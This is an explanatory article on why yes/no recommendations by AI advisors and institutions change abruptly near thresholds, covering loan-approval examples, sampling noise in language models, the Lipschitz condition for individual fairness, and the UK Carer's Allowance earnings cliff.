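# Decision stability near thresholds in AI advisors

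## Cases, scores and thresholds

An AI advisor is a computer system that takes in the facts of a person's situation and recommends what to do. Most now run on language models, which are programs that have learned to write from large amounts of text. Decision stability means that small changes in the facts cause only small changes in the advice. It is hardest to achieve near a threshold, the point at which the advice switches from one option to another, because two people in nearly identical situations can fall on opposite sides of it and get different advice. Lenders, benefit offices and doctors had the same problem long before AI because they also turn measurements into yes-or-no decisions.

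People already consult such systems on decisions with real consequences. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI tools for it (Kemp, *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*).

### One application in 41 versions

Suppose a lender gives a woman's loan application to an AI advisor. The application lists her income, her debts and her credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that American lenders use to summarize how reliably someone has repaid past debts. Raising the score from 600 to 640 one point at a time, with everything else fixed, gives 41 versions of the application. Each version is a *case*, the full set of facts that the advisor receives.

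A fact is *relevant* if it should affect the recommendation and *irrelevant* otherwise. The credit score is relevant because people with higher scores default less often. The applicant's name is irrelevant, and so is the order in which the form lists income and debts. A model may still respond to irrelevant facts. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of White Americans in the other. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, 12 times in favour of the White name and 10 times in favour of the Black name.

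The *recommendation* is what the applicant receives, here "approve" or "refuse". It is usually based on a *score*, a graded quantity such as a probability or a risk estimate. (The credit score is one of the facts, not a score in this sense.) Suppose the score in the example is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "approve", and that it rises by 0.02 with each point of credit score, from 0.11 at 600 to 0.91 at 640. The advisor recommends approval when the score exceeds a *threshold* of 0.5, which happens between credit scores of 619 and 620. American mortgage lenders have used 620 as a cut-off. The *margin* is the score minus the threshold, so it is −0.01 at 619 and +0.01 at 620.

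| Credit score | Score | Margin | Approvals expected in 100 runs, if the advisor draws its answer at random in line with the score | Recommendation, if the advisor always gives the more probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.11 | −0.39 | 11 | refuse |
| 610 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 31 | refuse |
| 619 | 0.49 | −0.01 | 49 | refuse |
| 620 | 0.51 | +0.01 | 51 | approve |
| 630 | 0.71 | +0.21 | 71 | approve |
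| 640 | 0.91 | +0.41 | 91 | approve |

The numbers are invented, but the structure is real. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every output of their model except "A" for approval and "B" for denial, then read the two logits, the raw numbers a language model computes for each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. They counted the decision as approval if the logit of A exceeded that of B, and used the logit of A minus the logit of B as the margin $M$. The average margin was negative at low credit scores and rose steadily from a score of about 600 upwards, as did the approval rate. With only two permitted answers, $M = \ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of approval. A margin threshold of 0 is therefore a probability threshold of 0.5, and a probability of 0.51 corresponds to a margin of 0.04.

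Programmers routinely separate the score from the recommendation. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem (how likely is rain tomorrow?) and a decision problem (should I take an umbrella?). A language model that replies in prose hides this division, since the user sees only the recommendation.

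### Three layers

Stability can mean different things for the internal score, the spread of answers over repeated runs, and the single recommendation the applicant receives.

Moving from 619 to 620 raises the score by 0.02, from 0.49 to 0.51, the same amount as every other step. The score is stable by any ordinary standard, but the recommendation based on it changes from refusal to approval.

A language model normally writes by drawing each word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable words come up. If the loan advisor draws its answer in line with its score, it approves in about 49 of 100 runs at 619 and about 51 at 620, so the spread of answers changes as gradually as the score. If it always gives the more probable answer, it approves in 0 runs at 619 and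 all 100 at 620. The same scores can therefore produce a gradual or an abrupt change in the answers, depending on how the system converts them into words.

Random drawing also makes flips easy to misread. Suppose a tester runs the 619 and 620 cases once each. The answers differ with probability 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.5002. Two runs of the 619 case alone differ with probability 2 × 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.4998. The tester will see a flip about half the time, almost entirely because of random drawing rather than the extra point of credit score. The *noise floor* is the amount by which answers vary when the identical prompt is repeated, and comparing single answers cannot show whether a flip rises above it.

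Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each answer as a draw from a distribution, which they estimate by repeating the question. They described a borrower with an income of €60,000, yearly debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, and supplied rules under which debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate the borrower using five wordings of the question, 100 times each at three temperatures. The borrower's ratio is 40%, ten percentage points from either edge of the band, so the right answer is "medium". Yet some runs returned "high", and how many did so depended strongly on the wording. A case can be far from any threshold in the written rule and still get mixed answers, presumably because the model's own score for it is near the point where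 its answer changes.

Measurements on deployed models show that a score can change while the recommendation stays the same, and that a recommendation can change while the score barely moves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a "decision model" that returns probabilities over permitted answers and writes no text. They asked it whether students' chemistry answers met given criteria, sending each request five times. The probabilities usually shifted slightly between passes, and only 4% to 36% of items, depending on how the question was framed, had identical values in all five. But with a plain yes/no question, only 2.9% of the verdicts changed, all on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold.

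The score can also change a lot without changing the recommendation. Between 600 and 610, the loan advisor's score nearly triples, from 0.11 to 0.31, but the recommendation is "refuse" both times. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a set of diagnostic tests for decision models, records similar cases, where the probabilities are in the right order but on the same side of 0.5. Movement towards the threshold can be a warning. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, treats a positive but shrinking margin as hidden instability, because the answer is the same but a smaller change could now flip it.

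Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model take the most probable word each time, does not fully remove the noise in commercial systems. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge which of two answers was better for each of 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged at temperature zero. The overall result stayed within about one point on a 100-point scale, but individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts where a separate run had shown an exact tie, and on roughly 5% of those where it had shown a clear preference. Changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled in the average, so the average is still good enough for ranking two models. But an applicant gets only one answer, which could be different on a rerun.

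The same pattern appears in manufacturing. Manufacturers approve a production process by estimating, from a limited sample of parts, an index of how well the process keeps within its tolerances, and comparing the estimate with a cut-off such as 1.33. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examined 880 measured characteristics. Approval practically never reversed for the median characteristic, but it reversed more than a fifth of the time for about 8% of them. Reversals were negligible beyond about 0.5 units from the cut-off.

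### Stability, accuracy, calibration and repeatability

Stability means that an advisor treats similar cases similarly. Accuracy means that its recommendations are right, for instance that the people it approves go on to repay. Calibration means that its scores, read as probabilities, match what happens, so about 80% of the applicants given an 80% chance of repaying should repay. Repeatability means that the advisor gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again.

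Any of these can be present without the others. The written rule "approve from 620 upwards" is perfectly repeatable, but its decision changes abruptly at 620. An advisor that refuses everyone is repeatable and perfectly stable, but wrong about every applicant who would have repaid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the repeatability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, separately from their success. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs on a task, the measure is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Calibration needs particular care with language models, because the probability a model gives the word "approve" is not an estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying. A model could rightly give "approve" a probability of 0.99 for an applicant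 whose chance of repaying is 0.85.

The advisor that refuses everyone also shows that stability can be good or bad, since it rightly ignores the applicant's name but wrongly ignores her credit score. Ignoring irrelevant facts, responding in proportion to relevant ones, and being right are separate properties, and a test of one provides little evidence about the others.

### Why a yes/no recommendation must jump

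Let $r(c)$ be the recommendation at credit score $c$, with 0 for refusal and 1 for approval, and suppose that $r(600) = 0$ and $r(640) = 1$. If scores one point apart always got the same recommendation, then $r(601) = r(600) = 0$, so $r(602) = 0$, and so on up to $r(640) = 0$, which contradicts the assumption. So for at least one score from 600 to 639, adding one point changes the recommendation from refusal to approval.

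Finer steps do not help. Take any continuous path from a refused case to an approved one, perhaps with income and debts changing along the way, and let $t$ run from 0 to 1 along it. Let $t^*$ be the least upper bound of the values of $t$ at which the advisor refuses. The advisor refuses at $t^*$ or arbitrarily close below it, and approves at $t^*$ or arbitrarily close above it, so every stretch of the path around $t^*$, however short, contains both answers. Therefore, no yes/no advisor that gives both answers along a continuous path can meet the Lipschitz condition, which requires outcomes to differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the cases.

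The proof assumes nothing about how the advisor works, so a more capable model has the jump too. It doesn't establish where between 600 and 640 the jump falls, or that there is only one. The recommendation could flip any odd number of times in that range.

Lamport (2012) reaches a related result from physics in *Buridan's Principle*. A donkey stands between two bales of hay, and its position after a given time depends continuously on where it started. If it reaches the left bale from some starting points and the right bale from others, then from some points in between it will have reached neither by that time. A continuous mechanism that has to make an all-or-nothing choice may therefore take arbitrarily long to make it. Software that reads a credit score as a whole number avoids this delay, but its decision changes abruptly at the threshold.

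Lamport also considers the remedy most people propose first, a special action for undecided cases. The difficulty remains, because something must still decide whether a case is undecided. If the loan advisor refers every score from 0.45 to 0.55 to a human officer, it refers applicants with credit scores from 617 to 622. There are now two jumps, one between 616 and 617 and one between 622 and 623, though each may matter less to the applicant than a jump from refusal to approval.

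### Ways out

An advisor could recommend an amount instead of answering yes or no. The amount could rise in steps of €500 from nothing at a score of 600 to €20,000 at 640, so that a single point would never change it by more than €500. This may only require asking a different question. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) told language models from 2024 that a man with a given credit score, between 500 and 850, had come to the bank for a loan. In one version they asked whether the bank should approve the loan and restricted the output to "yes" or "no". In another they asked what interest rate the bank should offer and restricted the output to a number. Graded outputs are possible only when the good comes in degrees, as a loan amount or an interest rate does, so they would not work for a place on an operating list.

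The advisor can also randomise, approving with a probability equal to its score, so that one more point of credit score raises the applicant's chance of approval by 0.02. This is equivalent to drawing a new threshold for each applicant, uniformly between 0 and 1, and approving if the score exceeds it. Each draw still has a jump, consistent with the proof, but the jump falls in a different place each time, so the chance of approval changes smoothly. Because the threshold is random, two applicants with identical facts can get opposite answers.

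The remaining option is to accept the jump and choose where it falls. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the usual threshold of 0.5 is a default and may not suit the task. Suppose the score gives a calibrated estimate, $p$, of the chance of repayment, and the lender earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on an unpaid one. Approving a loan then makes money on average only if $1{,}000p > 4{,}000(1-p)$, that is, if $p$ exceeds 0.8. In the running example, using this threshold moves the jump from between scores of 619 and 620 to between 634 and 635.

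## The rule that similar cases get similar treatment

An advisor that says yes to some cases and no to others must switch abruptly somewhere, but the probability of each answer can still change gradually. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) bases a definition of fairness on that possibility. Its principle, individual fairness, is that people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment. One of its examples is an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a credit card company used to decide which card to show each visitor.

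### The Lipschitz condition

Let $M$ be a rule that assigns to each case $x$ a probability distribution $M(x)$ over the possible outcomes, here "approve" and "refuse". The advisor draws its recommendation from that distribution. The rule meets the Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of cases $x$ and $y$,

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y).$$

On the right, $d$ is the *similarity metric*, which gives the distance between two cases for the decision at hand. On the left, $D$ measures how differently the advisor treats them. The first choice of Dwork and colleagues for $D$ is the total variation distance,

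$$D_{tv}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a} |P(a) - Q(a)|,$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes $a$. With two outcomes this is just the difference between the approval probabilities, so probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are 0.02 apart. A certain refusal and a certain approval are 1 apart, the maximum.

The outcomes have to be distributions because an advisor with one fixed answer for each case can only produce a $D$ of 0 or 1. Any two cases less than 1 apart would then need the same answer. By the proof in the previous section, such an advisor could not give both answers along a scale of small steps.

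Many later papers, including the survey of fairness measures *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), add a constant $L$ and require $D(M(x), M(y)) \le L \, d(x, y)$. Dwork and colleagues have no separate constant because they build the scale into $d$. The two forms are equivalent, since doubling $L$ has the same effect as doubling every distance. The constant is convenient when $d$ is in natural units such as credit-score points, and $L$ is then the largest permitted change in treatment per point.

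Total variation gives little weight to differences in rare outcomes. If one applicant has a 0.1% chance of approval and another has 1%, they are only 0.009 apart, although the second is ten times as likely to get the loan. Dwork and colleagues also offer a stricter measure, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome, which puts the same pair 2.3 apart. Under that measure, a rule can't refuse one applicant for certain and give a similar one any chance of approval. The examples below use total variation.

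### The loan example with a 40-point metric

Suppose two applicants differ only in credit score, and a 40-point difference counts as a distance of 1. Applicants at 619 and 620 are then 1/40 = 0.025 apart. A hard cut-off at 620 refuses the first and approves the second, so their treatment differs by 1, forty times what the condition allows. Under the condition, the approval probability can rise by at most 0.025 per point, so going from 0 to 1 takes at least 40 points.

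The loan advisor from the previous section passes this test if it draws its answers at random according to its score, which rises by 0.02 per point. It fails if it always gives the more probable answer. Dwork and colleagues note that further processing of a drawn outcome never breaks the condition, but this doesn't cover picking the more probable answer, which acts on the probability instead of the draw. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) describes the same failure in systems that mix thresholds with a fixed amount of randomness. A gap remains between the odds for two scores on opposite sides of a threshold, even as the distance between the scores shrinks to zero.

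A fixed cut-off on a continuous scale fails the condition even with a larger constant, for the reason given in the previous section. A random threshold can meet it, and Zuo and Khalili (2026) show in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that it is enough to draw the threshold from a distribution whose density stays below a cap. In the loan example the cap is 0.025 per point, so the threshold has to be spread over at least 40 points.

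Applicants can raise their scores with effort, which moves the jump from refusal to approval but doesn't remove it. If they know the cut-off is 620 and a loan is worth the effort of gaining up to 15 points, everyone who starts at 605 or above will reach 620, and the jump will be just below a starting score of 605.

The condition constrains each applicant's chance of approval but leaves open whether the draws for different applicants are linked. If the approval probability rises evenly from 0 at a score of 600 to 1 at 640, it is 0.475 at 619 and 0.5 at 620. If the lender draws a separate random threshold between 0 and 1 for each applicant, applicants with these two scores get different answers half the time. If it draws one threshold for everybody, they get different answers only when the threshold falls between 0.475 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.025.

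*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that a single shared threshold preserves the condition exactly in this stronger sense, and that thresholds that vary independently from case to case can do almost as badly as tossing a coin for each applicant. But sharing a threshold makes the total number of approvals unpredictable. With a thousand applicants at 620, a shared threshold approves all of them or none. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which nearby cases usually share a threshold and distant ones usually do not.

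### What gradual approval costs in accuracy

If a rule's probability of approval rises gradually over a 40-point range of credit scores, it will sometimes approve the weaker of two applicants and refuse the stronger. How much this matters depends on how informative the credit score is.

Suppose first that it is perfectly informative, so that everyone above 620 would repay and nobody below would, and that applicants' scores spread evenly between 600 and 640. A cut-off at 620 makes no errors. The gradual rule gets 25% of these applicants wrong, and no rule that meets the condition can do better. To see this, take two applicants, one $k$ points below 620 and one $k$ points above, and let $f$ be the approval probability. The expected number of errors on the pair is

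$$f(620-k) + 1 - f(620+k) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{2k}{40},$$

because the two are $2k$ points apart. Averaged over $k$ from 0 to 20, this gives half an error per pair, or a quarter per applicant.

Real scores are less informative. If the chance of repayment rises evenly from 10% at 600 to 90% at 640, even the cut-off misclassifies many people, and the gradual rule adds fewer further errors.

| Chance of repayment between 600 and 640 | Errors with a cut-off at 620 | Errors with the 40-point climb |
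|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 0% to 100% at 620 | 0% | 25% |
| Rises evenly from 10% to 90% | 30% | 36.7% |
| 50% throughout | 50% | 50% |

The extra error at a score $c$ is $|2p(c) - 1| \times q(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the chance of repayment and $q(c)$ is the probability that the gradual rule departs from the cut-off's answer. In the second row, departures are most common around 620, but they add almost no error there because the chance of repayment is close to 50%. The extra error peaks at ten percentage points, at scores of 610 and 630. There is no extra error outside the 40-point range, so if scores are spread evenly from 500 to 740, the 25% in the first row is about 4% of all applicants.

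Dwork and colleagues treat the trade-off as an optimisation problem. The lender states its loss for each outcome in each case, and a linear program (a standard method for minimising a quantity under linear constraints) finds the rule with the lowest loss that meets the condition. Zuo and Khalili do the same for thresholds. They divide the possible thresholds into bins, estimate the error rate in each, and minimise the average error subject to the cap on probability per bin. The solution gives each bin as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the bins with the lowest error. In the loan example these are the 40 points around 620, so the even climb in the table is the optimum.

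### Where the distances come from

All of these results depend on the 40-point figure, which is invented. If 10 points counted as a distance of 1, the cut-off would exceed the condition's limit by a factor of 10 instead of 40, and a climb from 615 to 625 would satisfy it. So the most serious objection to the condition is that there is no agreed metric.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that justifying the metric was one of the hardest parts of their approach. They imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They gave credit scores as an example of a metric already in use, though they remarked that these look more like a measure of quality than of similarity.

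Similarity depends on the task, so comparing lists of facts is not enough. Wang and colleagues point out that a young, obese person and an old, fit one may have a similar risk of stroke despite their very different records. Leaving out sensitive facts such as ethnicity is not enough either. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls that approach too permissive, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity.

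One response is to learn the metric from people's judgments. In an early method by Ilvento, judges said which of two people was more similar to a third and gave a few distances as numbers. According to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026), such numbers may be hard to get in practice, and Ilvento's method requires error-free comparisons. The paper's method learns from the comparisons with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of noisy choices between two options.

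In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that averaging over many judges cancels random mistakes but leaves any prejudice they share intact, so the bias ends up in the similarity metric. He proposes using individual fairness alongside checks on how whole groups fare, which can expose biases that only show up in the aggregate.

Another response is to have a second algorithm find the facts that best predict the outcome and weight them accordingly. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that this algorithm could itself be unfair, and that testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require yet another metric. Also, several models can usually predict the outcome equally well while relying on different facts. For repayment, one model might rely mainly on credit score and another mainly on debts, and each would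 imply different distances between the same applicants.

Eva would drop individual comparisons and require that the difference between two groups' average risk scores match the difference in how often the predicted event happens in each group. This avoids the need for a measure of how similar individuals are, but it gives up the protection that matters near a threshold. Eva concedes that swapping the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group leaves the group's average unchanged. For the same reason, the test can't detect when two nearly identical applicants get opposite answers.

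Fleisher's deeper objection is that a metric presupposes the moral judgments it is supposed to provide. A university might admit the students most likely to succeed, in a society where racism makes Black students less likely to succeed. If its metric counts race as a relevant difference, the university can prefer White applicants and still meet the condition. A second university that practises affirmative action can also meet the condition, using a metric that treats a White applicant with a test score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. Distinguishing the two requires a prior view about which uses of race are fair. Fleisher concludes that the condition can't define fairness, but accepts that it could be useful once people have made the moral judgments. A metric can then combine those judgments, and people can use the condition to identify decisions that depart from them.

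It may be impossible to measure how similar two cases are when the values involved have no common scale. In Fleisher's example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide. If indecision means that the two are equally far from the ideal student, their distances must be equal both before and after the retest. But the higher score must bring Claire closer to the ideal, while Bridget's distance stays the same, so no set of distances can fit the example.

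The argument works only if the committee's indecision means that the distances are exactly equal. If the committee just can't rank distances that are close together, suitable numbers exist, such as 0.30 for Bridget and 0.31 then 0.29 for Claire. But the condition requires those numbers, and the committee's judgments would not determine them. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, which would constrain decisions less because it doesn't record how much more similar they are.

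Similarity is easier to define for loans than for admissions. A lender can define the distance between two applicants as the difference in their chances of repaying, which puts income, debts and credit score on one scale. The lender still has to estimate those chances, and someone has to decide which facts it may use.

### A rule that refuses everyone

An advisor that refuses every applicant meets the Lipschitz condition under any metric, since it treats all applicants identically. This is one reason Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with a loss to minimise. A lender that earns money on good loans would not choose to refuse everyone. But this safeguard comes from the lender's interests, not the condition, so it disappears if the lender has no reason to want the applicants' business.

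Fleisher argues that treating similar people similarly does not guarantee fairness. A system that recommends rejecting every college application treats similar people similarly, yet applicants who could have succeeded can rightly call it unfair. A system that adds the same arbitrary amount to everyone's predicted risk of reoffending is open to the same complaint. Fleisher considers the reply that these rules are bad in some other way, perhaps unjust but not unfair, and rejects it because the applicants' complaint of unfairness seems apt.

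*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes comparative justice, which concerns what a person gets relative to others, from non-comparative justice, which concerns what she is due on her own merits. The Lipschitz condition is purely comparative, so it does not address the rejected students' complaint, which is non-comparative. On this reading, the counterexample shows that the condition is incomplete, which matters only to someone who takes it as a full definition of fairness.

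Eva formulates a companion requirement, the inverse Lipschitz condition $D(M(x), M(y)) \ge d(x, y)$, which requires dissimilar cases to get dissimilar treatment and so rules out refusing everyone. Together the two conditions require $D = d$, which suits risk scores better than recommendations. If the distance between applicants is the difference in their chances of repaying, a score that equals the chance of repaying meets both conditions exactly. A yes/no recommendation under the 40-point metric can't meet both. Applicants at 600, 640 and 680 are all at least 1 apart, so every pair would need opposite answers, which is impossible for three applicants when there are only two answers.

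### Better facts and worse outcomes

The condition also limits only how much the outcome may change, not in which direction, because $d(x, y) = d(y, x)$. An approval probability that *falls* evenly from 1 at 600 to 0 at 640 meets the condition just as well as one that rises evenly from 0 to 1. A metric can give some facts more weight than others, and it can set the distance between two applicants who differ only in name to zero, but it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline.

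A rule is monotone if better facts never lead to a worse outcome, so an applicant who is at least as good as another in every relevant respect has at least as high a chance of approval. Neither monotonicity nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. The cut-off at 620 is monotone but not Lipschitz, and the falling probability is Lipschitz but not monotone. A rule that refuses everyone satisfies both conditions.

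Monotonicity applies to each comparison separately, which makes it stricter than a rule about averages. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with a national agency that must fund poorer schools at least as often as richer ones. If the rule covers only the national average, richer schools can still get funded more often in some states. A monotone rule prevents this in every state. Monotonicity depends on agreement about which direction is better, which is clear for a credit score but not for an applicant's age.

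### Comparing a person with herself

*Fairness and Machine Fairness*, which credits the idea of counterfactual fairness to Kusner and colleagues (2017), defines a decision as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. This test compares two versions of the same person, while the Lipschitz condition compares two similar people. They are easy to confuse because both involve changing a case and watching the outcome.

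Changing a person's group may change other facts about them too. Suppose past discrimination has lowered a woman's credit score from 640 to 619. Under the 40-point climb, her chance of approval is 0.475, and without the discrimination it would have been 1. The difference of 0.525 is the most the Lipschitz condition allows for a 21-point gap, but the decision is not counterfactually fair. Conversely, a hard cut-off on a fact that group membership doesn't influence is counterfactually fair but breaks the Lipschitz condition.

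Swapping the name on an application, as Tripathy and Buckmann did, is a narrower test than either because it holds every other fact fixed. Passing it reveals little about how a model treats similar people. *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) compared an ordinary statistical model of German credit data with two models trained for individual fairness. For some sensitive facts, the ordinary model's predictions were as stable as those of the other two when only those facts changed.

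### Too many pairs

The condition covers every pair of cases, and 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. The set of possible applicants is far larger, so a rule that treats this year's applicants consistently may not treat next year's consistently.

The 41 versions of the loan application differ on a single scale and form 820 pairs. Testing the 40 one-point steps is enough, because if no step changes the approval probability by more than 0.025, then no gap of $k$ points changes it by more than $0.025k$. But if income, debts and credit score can each take 41 values, there are about 69,000 cases and 200,000 single steps to test. That is far fewer than the 2.4 billion pairs, but still a lot of questions to put to an advisor.

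Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) search for violations instead of checking everything. Their monitor is meant for people such as a university employee who oversees automated scores for doctoral applicants. Given an applicant, it looks for other inputs, real or hypothetical, whose scores differ from the applicant's by more than the rule allows. They also replace the constant $L$ with a function $f$ and require $D \le f(d)$, so the permitted difference in scores need not be proportional to the distance between inputs.

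Others weaken the condition itself, partly because it is so strict. In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formalise the legal maxim that like cases should get like decisions. They find that it decides far more cases than most people would want, although critics had called it empty. Fleisher reports that in their analysis the maxim forbids even a minimum driving age.

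The usual relaxation is local. It requires $D(M(x), M(y)) \le L\,d(x, y)$ only for pairs within some radius $\tau$ of each other, where $d(x, y) \le \tau$. The reason, according to Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, is that enforcing the condition on all pairs can make a model less accurate.

A hard cut-off still violates this relaxed condition. The applicants at 619 and 620 are within any sensible radius of each other, and if there are applicants at every score, the limits on the small steps add up to the full condition. The local version helps only where there are gaps between scores. If every applicant scored either below 610 or above 630, a lender using a radius of 10 points could refuse the first group and approve the second.

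Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, relax the definition further by comparing each person with an average of her neighbours instead of with each neighbour in turn. Person $i$ gets the score

$$\text{IF}_i = \Big| f(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij} f(x_j) \Big|,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for her and the weights $P_{ij}$ add up to 1. Only people within the radius $\tau$ have any weight, and closer ones have more. A high value means that her prediction is out of line with those of similar people. The pairwise condition identifies pairs that break the rule. This score identifies individuals, which is more useful to someone deciding whose application to review, and Zhao and Ng also use it as a penalty in training.

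Suppose the cut-off is 620, with one applicant at each score, a radius of 5 points and, for simplicity, equal weights. The neighbours of the applicant at 619 run from 614 to 624, including herself, and 5 of the 11 are approved. Their average outcome is 0.45 and hers is 0, so her score on the measure is the difference, 0.45. Applicants below 615 or above 624 score 0 on the measure because all their neighbours get the same answer as they do.

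Zhao and Ng prove that if the local pairwise condition holds, nobody's score exceeds $L\tau$, which here is 5/40 = 0.125. The applicant at 619 scores far above that, so the score reveals the cut-off. But a score within the bound doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because differences in opposite directions can cancel in the middle of a steep, even rise. If the approval probabilities at 619, 620 and 621 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the applicant at 620 matches the average of the three and scores 0, yet each one-point step changes the probability by twelve times what the 40-point metric allows.

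The score also depends on who else applies. If 20 more people with scores from 614 to 618 apply and are refused, the average around 619 falls from 0.45 to 0.16, and the applicant there looks much more consistently treated although her own case hasn't changed. Someone with no neighbours scores a perfect 0 because her average includes only herself. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have neighbours other than themselves alongside the scores, and they suggest using a fixed reference population to judge applicants who arrive one at a time.

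## Cliffs and tapers in benefits and credit scoring

Institutions tend to set a cut-off at a number that is easy to check, often as a stand-in for something that is hard to check. They rarely consider how similar the people on either side of it are. Britain's Carer's Allowance, for example, is a weekly benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone with a disability. In the 2026–27 tax year it pays £86.45 a week to carers who earn no more than £204 a week after tax. A carer who earns £204.01 gets nothing for that week.

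The UK Government's *Carer's Allowance Call for Evidence*, which ran in July and August 2026, describes the earnings limit as an indirect way of ensuring that the disabled person gets enough care. Presumably, someone who earns more is assumed to work too many hours to provide that care. Since April 2025 the government has set the limit at 16 hours' pay at the National Living Wage, the legal minimum for most adults. At the 2026–27 rate of £12.71 an hour, that is £203.36, which the government rounds up to £204.

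The link protects carers from losing their allowance because of a pay rise ordered by the government. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the minimum wage will rise to £13.21 in April 2027, so 16 hours will pay £211.36. If the limit stayed at £204, a carer who kept the same job and hours would lose the whole allowance.

Raising the limit does not reduce the drop in benefits above it. In *Carer's Allowance* (2026), a written answer to the UK Parliament, the minister Stephen Timms put the cost of the new limit at £500 million and expected it to add over 60,000 recipients by 2029–30.

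### What a penny costs

An effective marginal tax rate is the share of an extra pound of earnings that a person loses to tax and reduced benefits. A carer whose weekly earnings rise from £204 to £204.01 gains a penny and loses £86.45 in Carer's Allowance, a rate of 864,500%. *End to Carer's Allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026* (Lanyon, 2026) gives the yearly figures as 52p more in wages and £4,495.40 less in allowance.

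The percentage is so large only because the step is so small. An extra hour of work is a more realistic step. A carer who goes from 16 to 17 hours a week at £12.71 an hour gains £12.71 and loses £86.45, a rate of 680%, which leaves her £73.74 a week worse off. She has to earn £290.45 a week to have as much money as she had when she earned £204. Economists call the range between those two earnings levels a dominated range, because everyone in it could have more money by working less.

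The table compares the present rule with two tapers. Under one, the allowance falls by £1 for each £1 earned above £204. Under the other, it falls by 55p, the same rate as Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Earnings are after tax, and the totals leave out other benefits and any tax on the allowance.

| Weekly earnings | Total income under the cliff | Total with a £1 taper | Total with a 55p taper |
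|---|---|---|---|
| £180.00 | £266.45 | £266.45 | £266.45 |
| £204.00 | £290.45 | £290.45 | £290.45 |
| £204.01 | £204.01 | £290.45 | £290.45 |
| £250.00 | £250.00 | £290.45 | £311.15 |
| £290.45 | £290.45 | £290.45 | £329.35 |
| £361.18 | £361.18 | £361.18 | £361.18 |

The £1 taper satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $L = 1$, since the allowance never changes by more than £1 for each £1 change in earnings. The cliff would need $L = 8{,}645$ even if earnings moved only in whole pennies.

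The drop is smaller for some carers. About two thirds of recipients also get Universal Credit, which treats Carer's Allowance as income and is reduced by the same amount. If they lose the allowance, their Universal Credit should rise to compensate. But the Department for Work and Pensions concedes in its *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* that some people have had to repay one benefit while it owed them arrears of the other. It expects to start offsetting these debts and arrears automatically in 2027–28 at the earliest.

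### How small excesses became large debts

A cliff does most harm to people who don't know which side of it they are on. If a carer earns £205 a week for a year and nobody notices, she has earned £52 more than the rule allows and owes £4,495.40. With a taper that cut the benefit by £1 for each £1 over the limit, she would owe £52.

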